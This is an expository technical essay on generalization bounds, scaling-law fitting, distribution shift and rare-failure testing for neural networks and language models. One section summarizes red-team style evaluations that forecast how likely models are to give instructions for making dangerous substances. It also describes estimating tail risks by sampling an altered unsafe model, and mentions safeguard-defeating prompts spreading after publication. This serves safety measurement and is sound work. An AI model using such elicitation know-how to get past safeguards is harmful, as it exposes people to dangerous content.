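Loog and colleagues prove that for linear models with any of three standard losses, and for any sample size *n*, some distribution makes the average risk higher with *n* + 1 examples than with *n*. This is consistent with the classical theorem, because the average risk can rise and fall while staying below a bound that falls steadily. Conversely, a program that memorizes its training labels and gives a default answer elsewhere never gets worse on average as examples are added, although its VC dimension is infinite.

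Regularization is the usual fix. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) studies a penalty on large weights, which can remove the peak in linear regression if its strength is tuned well. But Loog and colleagues found a case in which the risk fell steadily as data grew without a penalty, and rose for a while with a small one. A developer can instead compare the old and new models on held-out data, and replace the old one only if the new one scores better by more than the margin of error.

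### The floor in a scaling law

The size of a language model limits how much it can gain from more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred models, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, the expected loss is about

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains for any model because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

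Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original plots. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, with the loss in nats per token. The table compares a model that stays at one billion weights with one that gets a new weight for every 20 tokens of text:

| Training tokens | Loss with 1 billion weights | Loss with one weight per 20 tokens |
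|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 200 billion | 2.33 | 2.13 |
| 2 trillion | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| 20 trillion | 2.20 | 1.88 |
| No limit | 2.17 | 1.82 |

According to the formula, no amount of text would bring the smaller model's loss below 2.17 nats, while a model with ten billion weights would get below that with 200 billion tokens. The smaller model's gap can still shrink to zero, since the gap is zero when the training loss and the expected loss are both 2.17.

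The last term of the formula, B/D^β, also goes to zero as D grows, and it is easy to mistake for the gap. It measures how far the expected loss is above the floor for that model size, while the gap measures how far it is above the training loss. The two are related by

gap = B/D^β + (floor − training loss)

If the model with one billion weights goes through its 20 billion tokens once, its training loss is close to its expected loss of 2.53. The gap is therefore close to zero, even though the last term is 0.36. Finzi and colleagues note that when a language model is trained on few passes through its text, the gap is usually tiny compared with the rest of the loss. If a model goes through a small text many times, its training loss can fall below the floor, and the gap is then larger than the distance between its expected loss and the floor.

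### Forecasts from fitted curves

A scaling law can predict a loss well without guaranteeing it. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions and used it to forecast the losses of five models trained later with more compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most, but the fit puts no limit on how often such forecasts will fail. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes a failure with language models trained on repeated text of mixed quality. At high compute, the usual formula predicted lower losses than the larger models reached.

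The limit as data grow is also the part of the curve researchers find hardest to estimate. *Skaling* (2026) explains that the other constants can shift to compensate for a wrong value of E, so quite different sets of constants fit the same data almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts the search from each of 4,500 points on a grid and keeps the best result.

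Even careful researchers can get a scaling law's constants wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 didn't fit the data, because the search for the best fit had stopped too early and the printed values were rounded too much. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500.

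The formula may also be wrong. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the effects of model size and data were not fully separable, and that a formula that lets them interact better predicted the losses of a model with 1.7 billion weights. The fitted exponents also depend on which weights researchers count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a case in which including the weights that represent the vocabulary raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

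These errors matter more the further a forecast reaches. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent makes the forecast's uncertainty grow with the logarithm of its distance from the fitted models. It also warns that changing the data or the training method can change the curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reviews more than 50 papers and concludes that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. Zhao recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

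Still, a scaling law is more useful than the classical theorem to a developer choosing between buying more text and building a larger model. The theorem doesn't estimate the floor, and its bound on the gap is usually too large to affect the choice.

### Models that grow with the data

Developers of large models mostly enlarge the model as the data grow. The compute-optimal rule calls for about 20 tokens per weight, so under it the model class grows with the data set.

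The finite-class bound does not shrink when the number of weights grows in proportion to the data. Suppose we count each token as an independent example and measure error rates. With 32-bit weights and 20 tokens per weight, the bound is √(32 × 0.693/40), or 74 percentage points, for a model of any size. With 4-bit weights, it is 26 points.

Negrea and colleagues extend uniform convergence to such sequences of growing problems by asking whether the worst gap in the class for each sample size goes to zero along the sequence. It does if the VC dimension grows more slowly than the number of examples. For ordinary networks, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a constant ratio of tokens to weights doesn't meet this condition.

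The actual gap may shrink anyway. Finzi and colleagues point out that if the gap fell more slowly than the avoidable part of the training loss, it would eventually make up most of the avoidable loss on new text. They note that nobody has observed this. Their bounds also tighten somewhat as language models grow.

### Bounds that rose while the error fell

A bound based on the number of weights at least falls as *n* grows if the network stays the same. Some newer bounds use the sizes of the trained weights instead, which was supposed to make them tighter. Nagarajan and Kolter measured how these bounds change with the size of the training set in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019).

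In one experiment, five-layer networks learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with the weights updated after every example. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as many examples cut it to about 37% of its earlier value. Two well-known generalization bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, so the same increase in data made them at least about 4.8 times as large.

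These bounds have √n in the denominator, but their numerators grew faster than √n. With more examples, the weights ended further from their starting values, and the product of the layers' norms grew roughly in proportion to *n*. So a √n in the denominator doesn't guarantee that a bound shrinks to zero if its other quantities come from the trained network. The bounds behaved better when the network processed larger batches of examples between updates, so these results don't show that such bounds always grow.

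Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better proof could make uniform convergence bounds useful. Such a proof could restrict the model class to the functions that training produces on typical data sets, and these functions all have low expected risk. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which even this restriction does not give a useful bound.

Each input has a signal part, which points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1, and a noise part, a long list of random numbers unrelated to the label. The classifier is linear. It starts at zero, and for each training example it adds the input, multiplied by the label, to its weights. For an example labeled +1, a positive score is right:

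| Example labeled +1 | Score from signal | Score from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | near 0 | about 4 |
| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The weights contain a copy of the training examples' noise, so that noise helps the classifier label them correctly. New noise hardly matches that copy if the list of random numbers is long enough. With 1,000 random numbers for every training example, the classifier errs on only about 1 in 25,000 new examples, but it is wrong on every training example whose noise has been reversed.

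Reversed noise has the same distribution as the original noise, so the reversed training set is as likely to occur as the real one. Uniform convergence allows a small share δ of data sets to be excluded, but the same ones must be excluded for every function. Each function has its own bad data set, the reversed version of its training set, and most of these bad data sets remain after the exclusion. On its bad data set, a function with an expected risk near 0% has an average loss of 100%, so the worst gap in the class is close to 100 percentage points.

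Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a network trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that large networks often learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

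The result covers only bounds that limit the difference between training and expected risk in both directions. On the reversed data sets, the functions have much higher training risk than expected risk, which would not lead anyone to trust a bad model. For this shrunken class, a bound only on how far expected risk exceeds training risk could still be small, because every function in the class has a low expected risk. But we know that only from how the problem was constructed, and Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, in effect limit both directions.

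The result also doesn't contradict the classical theorem, because the noise list must be longer than the training set and so grows with *n*. If the list's length stayed fixed, the VC dimension would be finite, and the worst gap would go to zero as *n* grew far beyond that length. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that even if uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class under every distribution, it may not explain why one method succeeds on one distribution.

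### The reply with a surrogate

Negrea and colleagues reply that uniform convergence can explain part of the success if it applies to a surrogate model instead of the trained one. For a trained model f and a surrogate q, the gap splits exactly into three parts:

R(f) − R_S(f) = [R(f) − R(q)] + [R(q) − R_S(q)] + [R_S(q) − R_S(f)]

A surrogate that depends less on details of the training set usually fits that set worse, which makes the last part larger. But uniform convergence may then hold for the surrogates, which would limit the middle part.

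The example uses strings of bits, labeled by whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learner labels every string correctly except the opposites of its training strings, which have every bit flipped. It gets those wrong unless they also appear in the training set. With 1,000 training strings of 40 bits, it makes no training errors, and its expected risk is below one in a billion. But a training set made of the opposite strings is just as likely as the original one, so uniform convergence fails as before.

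The surrogate replaces the first 20 bits of every training string with random bits, drawn again for each prediction. It misclassifies the opposite of a training string only about once in a million tries, because all 20 random bits would have to match. The expected risk is unchanged on average. The theorem then limits the original learner's average gap to about 0.7 points.

Negrea and colleagues warn that the method can become circular. If the surrogate retains no information about the training set, uniform convergence is not a problem, but the last part of the split then contains the whole gap that needed explaining.

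They also analyze linear regression with more weights than examples and noisy labels. The smallest weights that fit the data match the noisy labels exactly, so the training risk is zero. Under suitable conditions, the expected risk approaches the variance of the noise, which is the lowest any model could reach. The gap therefore does not shrink to zero, even though the model becomes as good as possible. The surrogate here is the model that the same method would produce from noiseless labels.

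The reply succeeds as an explanation because it shows that uniform convergence can be useful even when it fails for the trained model. But developers can't use it to certify a model, because nobody has the noise-free labels, and redrawing part of each example correctly requires knowing the distribution. The surrogates used to certify image classifiers and language models don't have this problem, because developers can build them from available data.

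### A bound that ignores the model

*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) proves a bound that doesn't depend on the model, so it applies even if the model keeps growing. The bound holds for any bounded loss. The proof starts from the fact that a computer can represent only a countable set of possible inputs. For a fixed distribution on such a set, the share of each input in the training data approaches its true probability as *n* grows. The gap therefore goes to zero eventually for every learning method, including the program that memorizes coin-flip labels, once the training data contain each possible photograph many times with both labels.

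How fast the gap shrinks depends on the data distribution's Rényi entropy, a family of measures of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If M possible examples are equally likely, the exponential of the entropy is M. Suzuki and Wang find that the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to this exponential.

We can understand the bound as a kind of compression bound. If a method ignores the order of the examples, anyone who knows how often each example appeared can rebuild the trained model. The main quantity in the formula is

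κ = the smallest value of n^a × exp((1 − a) × Hₐ) for a between 0 and 1

where Hₐ is the Rényi entropy of order *a*. This κ is never smaller than the expected number of different examples in the training set. The bound is roughly √(3κ ln n/(2n)) plus smaller terms inside the root, so it is useful only if most of the training examples are repeats.

Photographs and all but the shortest sentences almost never repeat, so κ is close to *n* and the bound exceeds 100 points. Even if only 1,000 examples were possible, all equally likely, the formula would require about 25 million training examples to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points at 95% confidence. Each possible example would then have appeared about 25,000 times, and a lookup table would do as well as a large network.

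Suzuki and Wang also prove that the dependence on entropy can't be removed in general. If we know only that the exponential of the entropy is at most 2*n*, every learning method has a distribution on which its expected error after *n* examples is at least 25% on average. The worst case is again a set of 2*n* equally likely inputs whose labels follow no pattern, unlike the labels of real photographs.

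One explanation of the random-label experiment is that drawing labels at random from ten classes increases the entropy, which multiplies the number of examples needed by ten. But the bound behind this explanation is vacuous for real images with either true or random labels, so it doesn't explain why the gap was small with true labels.

The theorem covers only training methods that always produce the same model from the same examples, whatever their order. This excludes stochastic gradient descent, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. They also concede that measuring the entropy would take at least as much data as successful learning does. Their conclusion that the bound justifies even larger models goes too far, because the bound shows only that a large model need not overfit once the data cover nearly everything that could occur. Developers of image and language models have far less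 data than that.

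## What if the data change, or the failures that matter are rare?

A guarantee for one distribution doesn't apply to another, and a low average error can hide failures that are rare or confined to one group. If the distribution has changed, a developer can test the model on labeled examples from the new one. Rare failures are harder to test for, because ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

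### A valid bound and a useless network

Suppose daytime photographs make up 95% of the cat and dog collection and night photographs the other 5%. The network mislabels 1% of the daytime photographs and half of the night ones. Its expected risk is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.45%. If the error rate on 10,000 test photographs is also 3.45%, Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected risk to 4.7% with 95% confidence.

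A customer then installs the network in a camera that works only at night. The network's error rate there is 50%, no better than guessing. The 4.7% bound is still true, because it applies to the old mix of photographs. Only the two groups' shares of the photographs have changed.

A developer who expects the mix to change can compute a bound for each group. The test set contains about 500 night photographs, so if each group's bound may fail with probability 2.5%, the limits are about 2.4% by day and 56% at night. The higher limit covers every mix of the two groups. But the developer has to think of the groups in advance, and the photographs within each group must not change. The drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set suggests that this is hard to ensure.

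The right answers can change too. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. The new user receives a different mix of email and may also disagree with the others about what counts as spam.

### Bounds based on the difference between distributions

Ben-David and colleagues call the distribution of the training data the source and the distribution where the model will be used the target. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

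target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Any two functions in the model class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of functions. It depends only on the inputs, so a developer can estimate it without labels. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

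The proof compares the trained model h with the function h* that achieves λ:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source inputs plus half the divergence.
3. On a source input, h and h* can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is therefore at most the sum of their source errors.

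The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

For the night camera, this bound is vacuous. A class of large networks contains two functions that agree on every daytime photograph and disagree on every night one. They disagree on 5% of source inputs and 100% of target inputs, so half the divergence is at least 95 points. With a VC dimension of one million and 50,000 unlabeled photographs from each distribution, the sampling term is about 8,600 points.

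A simpler model class would reduce both terms, but λ would still be unknown. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of email as everyone else but considers newsletters, a fifth of all email, to be spam, while the others don't. The divergence is zero, yet a filter with a source error of 3% will have a target error between 17% and 23%. Any label a filter gives a newsletter is wrong for either the new user or the others, so λ is at least 20%, but no one could detect this from unlabeled email.

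*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no procedure that uses only inputs can give an informative bound on how much the labeling rule has changed. The proof compares a case where the rule has not changed with one where it has changed completely, and the unlabeled data have exactly the same distribution in both. Ben-David and colleagues accordingly describe their bounds as relative to the best joint predictor, not absolute.

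### Progress with unlabeled data

Recent theory has removed a different term from the bound on target error. If a developer trains the most accurate classifier on the source data, the bound includes λ as well as the lowest source error in the class and a measure of how much the inputs changed. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that another training objective removes the lowest source error from the bound. If the best function in the class errs on 10% of examples and the distribution hasn't changed, λ is 20%, and the bound falls from 30% to 20%.

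The new objective is to find a model h such that, for every function f in the class, h and f disagree on target inputs no more often than f errs on the source, plus a small allowance. This holds for the function that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most that function's target error plus its disagreement with h on target inputs, so it is at most λ plus the allowance.

Stavropoulos also considers learners that may refuse to produce a model when they can't certify that it will transfer to the new data. They must produce one if the source and target inputs have the same distribution. In the newsletter example, such a learner would have to produce a model, and its guarantee would still contain the unknown λ.

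Practical methods usually assume that one labeling rule is correct for both the source and target distributions. The developer trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The developer uses the increase in disagreement from source to target to estimate how much the network's error could grow under the worst labeling rule consistent with the source data. The bound on target error is the sum of the network's source error, this increase in disagreement, and a margin for sampling error.

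Where the two distributions overlap, the critic has to agree with the network on some inputs and disagree with it on similar ones. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) therefore gives less weight to target inputs that resemble source inputs. On a range of image benchmarks, this reduced the average distance between the predicted and true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of valid bounds fell from 99% to 93%, although the formula allowed only 1% to fail. For networks trained to represent source and target images similarly, only 73% of the new bounds and 75% of the old ones were valid.

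*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in how both methods train the critic. Training can fully optimize its own objective without finding the greatest disagreement, which makes the bound too low. The paper's corrected method found a larger rise in disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios tested. It also assumes that the labeling rule stays the same.

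Another approach reweights the source examples to match the target. For the night camera, each night photograph would get a weight of 20 and each daytime photograph a weight of 0, so only 500 of 10,000 labeled examples would count. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) combines reweighting with a PAC-Bayes bound. The bound applies to the target only if the weights are right and the labeling rule hasn't changed.

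### Labels from the new setting

Labeled examples from the new distribution make all these assumptions unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues, who certified language models trained by reinforcement learning, also prove a bound for a different kind of problem from those in training. With *m* new problems and *n* answers to each, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on the new distribution ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

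The adapter's description length, which accounted for nearly all of the margin for the mathematics model, no longer appears because training finished before anyone used the new problems. About 310 labeled problems from a new domain therefore give the same 8.6-point margin as 456,285 training problems do through the compression bound (before the allowance for measuring training accuracy on a sample).

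Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialized models on the other three domains. All twelve bounds were informative, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best, giving a bound on general knowledge that was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy there. In the worst case, the bound on mathematics for a model trained on database queries was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy.

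The theorem requires a way to check answers in the new domain, and it covers only a model chosen without using the new labels. A developer may prefer to train on those labels. Ben-David and colleagues analyze training on a weighted mix of source and target examples, where the best weight depends on the divergence between the two domains and the number of examples from each. The retrained model would then need to be tested on fresh examples.

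If the distribution keeps changing, the developer has to keep testing. With 500 new labeled photographs every month, the margin is 5.5 points for a single test, or 7.4 points per test if all twelve bounds in a year must hold at once.

### The rule of three

Even on an unchanged distribution, an ordinary test says little about failures that are much rarer than one in the number of tests. A model that fails each independent test with probability p will pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the p for which this probability is 5%:

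(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million tests with no failures. If one of the three million fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million. Certifying one in a million despite one failure would take about 4.7 million tests.

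Bounds computed from training data have this limit too. Even the sharper compression bound for networks with no training errors includes the term ln(1/δ)/n, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, that would mean three million daily failures, and even a rate of one in a million would mean a thousand. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise predicts that behavior nobody saw during development will become prominent in deployment.

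Repeated answers to the same query don't count as tests on new queries. A developer could collect three million answers by asking each of 30,000 queries 100 times. If all the failures come from one in every 100,000 queries, the test has a 74% chance of including none of those queries.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This probability can be small but nonzero even if every sampled answer was harmless. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens.

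The method then extrapolates the highest of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large *n*,

ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ c − k × ln n

The constants c and k come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest-scoring queries. In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries, and each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln Q(n) by two-thirds:

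| n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

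The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the highest probabilities follow the formula. The test must be large enough to reach the range where the formula holds. The ten highest scores can also vary a lot by chance. The forecasts have no confidence level, and the experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. The forecasts may help a developer decide where to look for failures, but they don't provide the guarantee that three million tests without a failure would.

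Other methods estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and gives each answer less weight the less likely the original model is to give it by comparison. This takes about 500 samples to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000 for a given query, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling. The estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely fails in the same ways as the original.

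In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, repeatedly shifting effort toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalize underestimates, which may hide a real failure, more than overestimates, which only waste effort.

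### Average and consistent performance

An average also hides whether a model is reliable on any particular task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three slightly changed variants. The strict score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four prompts four times.

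| Model | Single answer correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 86% on the strict score. The single-answer score alone can't predict the strict one. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. If its mistakes were instead all in the same 3% of families, it would get all 16 right in the other 97%.

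Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from prompts that it got right only sometimes. Failing one prompt was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others in the family. So a developer can't assume that a model that passes one version of a task will pass a slightly different one.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary requests. They are also consistent with the mathematics of test-set bounds, since a developer can define the loss as 1 if any of the 16 answers is wrong and apply Hoeffding's inequality to that loss. But each family then counts as a single example, and with 136 families the margin is 10.5 points, even if we treat them as a random sample.

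Consistency matters most in long tasks. If a task requires 100 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, it will complete the task only about 90% of the time.

### When the model affects its own data

Labeling a photograph doesn't change it, but an agent's actions partly determine the situations it meets next. Zhu and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, the distribution of situations depends on the current model, which breaks the i.i.d. assumption behind standard bounds.

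Their own proof avoids the problem by treating a whole session as one example. In the database task, the model can send exploratory queries for up to five turns. The database always gives the same response to the same query, so the argument for a single answer also covers the session. The proof also covers random environments if their randomness doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't cover live tools that change, or environments that behave differently in use than in training.

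Sessions must also be independent. Suppose an agent manages a company's files and deletes an important one. Every later task that needs the file will fail, so a thousand tasks on that system may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. An updated agent will also make different choices that lead to different situations, so records of the old agent's work are not a random sample of what the new one will face.

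Users also adapt to a model. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, but they point out that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it as its abilities become clear. For example, a prompt that defeats a safeguard might occur once in ten million ordinary requests, too rarely for a test of three million to find it reliably. If someone published the prompt, thousands of people could use it the same day, which would raise the failure rate even though the model hadn't changed.

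A developer can still give a guarantee about conversations that have already happened. Suppose the developer picks 10,000 of last month's conversations at random and has people grade them. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for the whole month is at most 1.2 percentage points above the rate in the sample, even if users were adapting to the model all month. The random selection makes the bound valid, so the conversations don't have to be independent. To apply the result to next month, the developer has to assume that users will keep behaving the same way.

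## Can theory help choose a model when its bounds are loose?

A loose bound can still help a developer choose between models if it ranks them in the right order. Researchers have found measures that do this better than chance on average, but none that works reliably, and a few hundred held-out examples can rank models just as well. The theory also gives a reason to prefer simpler model classes, but the developer needs some knowledge of the problem to judge whether a simple class contains a good model.

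### Ranking without tightness

Suppose a developer has two networks with no training errors, and two valid bounds on their expected risks:

| Network | True expected risk | Bound A | Bound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 400% | 30% |
| Second | 8% | 700% | 12% |

A developer who picks the network with the lower bound gets the better network when using Bound A, which is vacuous for both networks, and the worse one when using Bound B, which is informative about both.

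Kawaguchi and colleagues warn that theoretical insights can mislead if they don't preserve the order of the true gaps. A training method designed from such a theory can do worse than a rule of thumb. Their exact formula for the gap preserves the full order because it is an equality, but evaluating it requires knowing the distribution. They leave open how to characterize the risk or the gap tightly while provably preserving at least part of the order.

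*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which participants had to provide a complexity measure, meaning a number that should be larger for networks with larger gaps. It notes that vacuous measures can still be informative if they allow comparisons between models.

### A test on 10,000 networks

The competition built on a large experiment by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), reported in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. Three values for each setting gave 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, and repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), brought the total above 10,000. They trained every network to the same low training loss so that a measure couldn't score well just by reflecting how far training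 had gone.

They computed about 40 measures for each network without using held-out data, then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by the true gap. The score is the share of network pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and −1 is a complete reversal. A second score compares only networks that differ in one setting, and averages over the settings. This keeps a measure from scoring well just because it tracks one setting. For example, a measure that captured only depth would score 0.36 on the first score but 0.11 on the second.

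| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus a random error of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. It ranked the networks worse than chance for all seven settings. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment but larger spectral bounds. The path norm is the length of the vector of path weights in the exact formula of Kawaguchi and colleagues.

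The last three measures concern how far the weights can move before the training error reaches 10%. In the PAC-Bayes measure the weights move at random, and in worst-case sharpness they move in the most harmful direction. The worst-case bound is always looser, yet it ranked the networks better, so a looser bound can be a better guide for choosing a model.

The best measure put about 74% of all pairs of models in the right order. When the two models differed in only one setting, it did about as well as measuring each gap with a random error of 2 percentage points. A developer can get that precision from a small test set, since the standard error is 2 points with 225 examples at a 10% error rate, or with 400 at 20%.

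### Averages and worst cases

An average score can hide cases where a measure always fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for each measure's worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, such as having four layers or five. They trained ten networks in each setting, which gave 100 pairs per comparison, and recorded how often a measure moved in the opposite direction to the gap. They discarded comparisons where the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

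About 1.6 million such evaluations covered 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each measure got the direction wrong every time in at least one comparison.

How well the measures worked depended on what changed between the networks. Most measures correctly fell when the training set grew, though some bounds based on the sizes of the weights rose, mostly for shallow, narrow networks. When depth changed, many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure worked well when the depth went from three layers to four, but failed completely when it went from four to five. Width was hard to study because widening these networks hardly changed their error, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the noisy ones were removed.

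Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest prediction. This standard is reasonable for an explanation but stricter than a developer needs, since a measure that was right 95% of the time could save a lot of work. However, the developer would have to check whether their own case was among the failures, which requires held-out data.

A bound can be valid and still depend on something irrelevant. One bound for linear classifiers grows with the length of the weight vector, so multiplying all the weights by ten makes the bound larger but changes none of the classifier's answers. The bound works for a support vector machine because training keeps the weights as small as the constraints allow, so their length reflects how well separated the classes are. If someone rescales the weights afterward, their length no longer reflects that separation.

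### Measures that change when the error does not

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can drastically alter a measure while barely affecting the network's performance.

Their main example is the path norm, one of the better measures in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They used two optimizers: stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

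| Optimizer | Learning rate | Approximate path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 100,000 at first | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.1 | Both rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at first | Falls about 10,000-fold |

Although the test errors were similar in all three cases, a developer who chose by path norm would strongly prefer Adam with a learning rate of 0.01.

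The path norm's response to wrong labels also reversed when the learning rate changed. With gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the training labels, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it rose. So a developer could not infer from a high path norm that the data were hard to learn.

Part of the reason is that weights can keep growing after a network has stopped making training errors. Larger scores for the right labels still reduce the usual training loss, even if no answer changes. Adam seems to cause more of this weight growth than gradient descent with momentum does. In one run with Adam, the path norm rose about 100-fold during training and was still rising after the network had fitted all its training examples.

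One could object that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the function changes. Two networks with the same test error can be different functions, so the path-norm experiment alone doesn't resolve this objection.

In some networks, normalization steps cancel the scale of the weights, so multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the output. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that ordinary training and a version with an exponentially growing learning rate can produce exactly the same function at every step, provided the penalty on large weights is adjusted to match. In their experiment on MNIST, the path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the learning rate grew faster, while the test error hardly changed.

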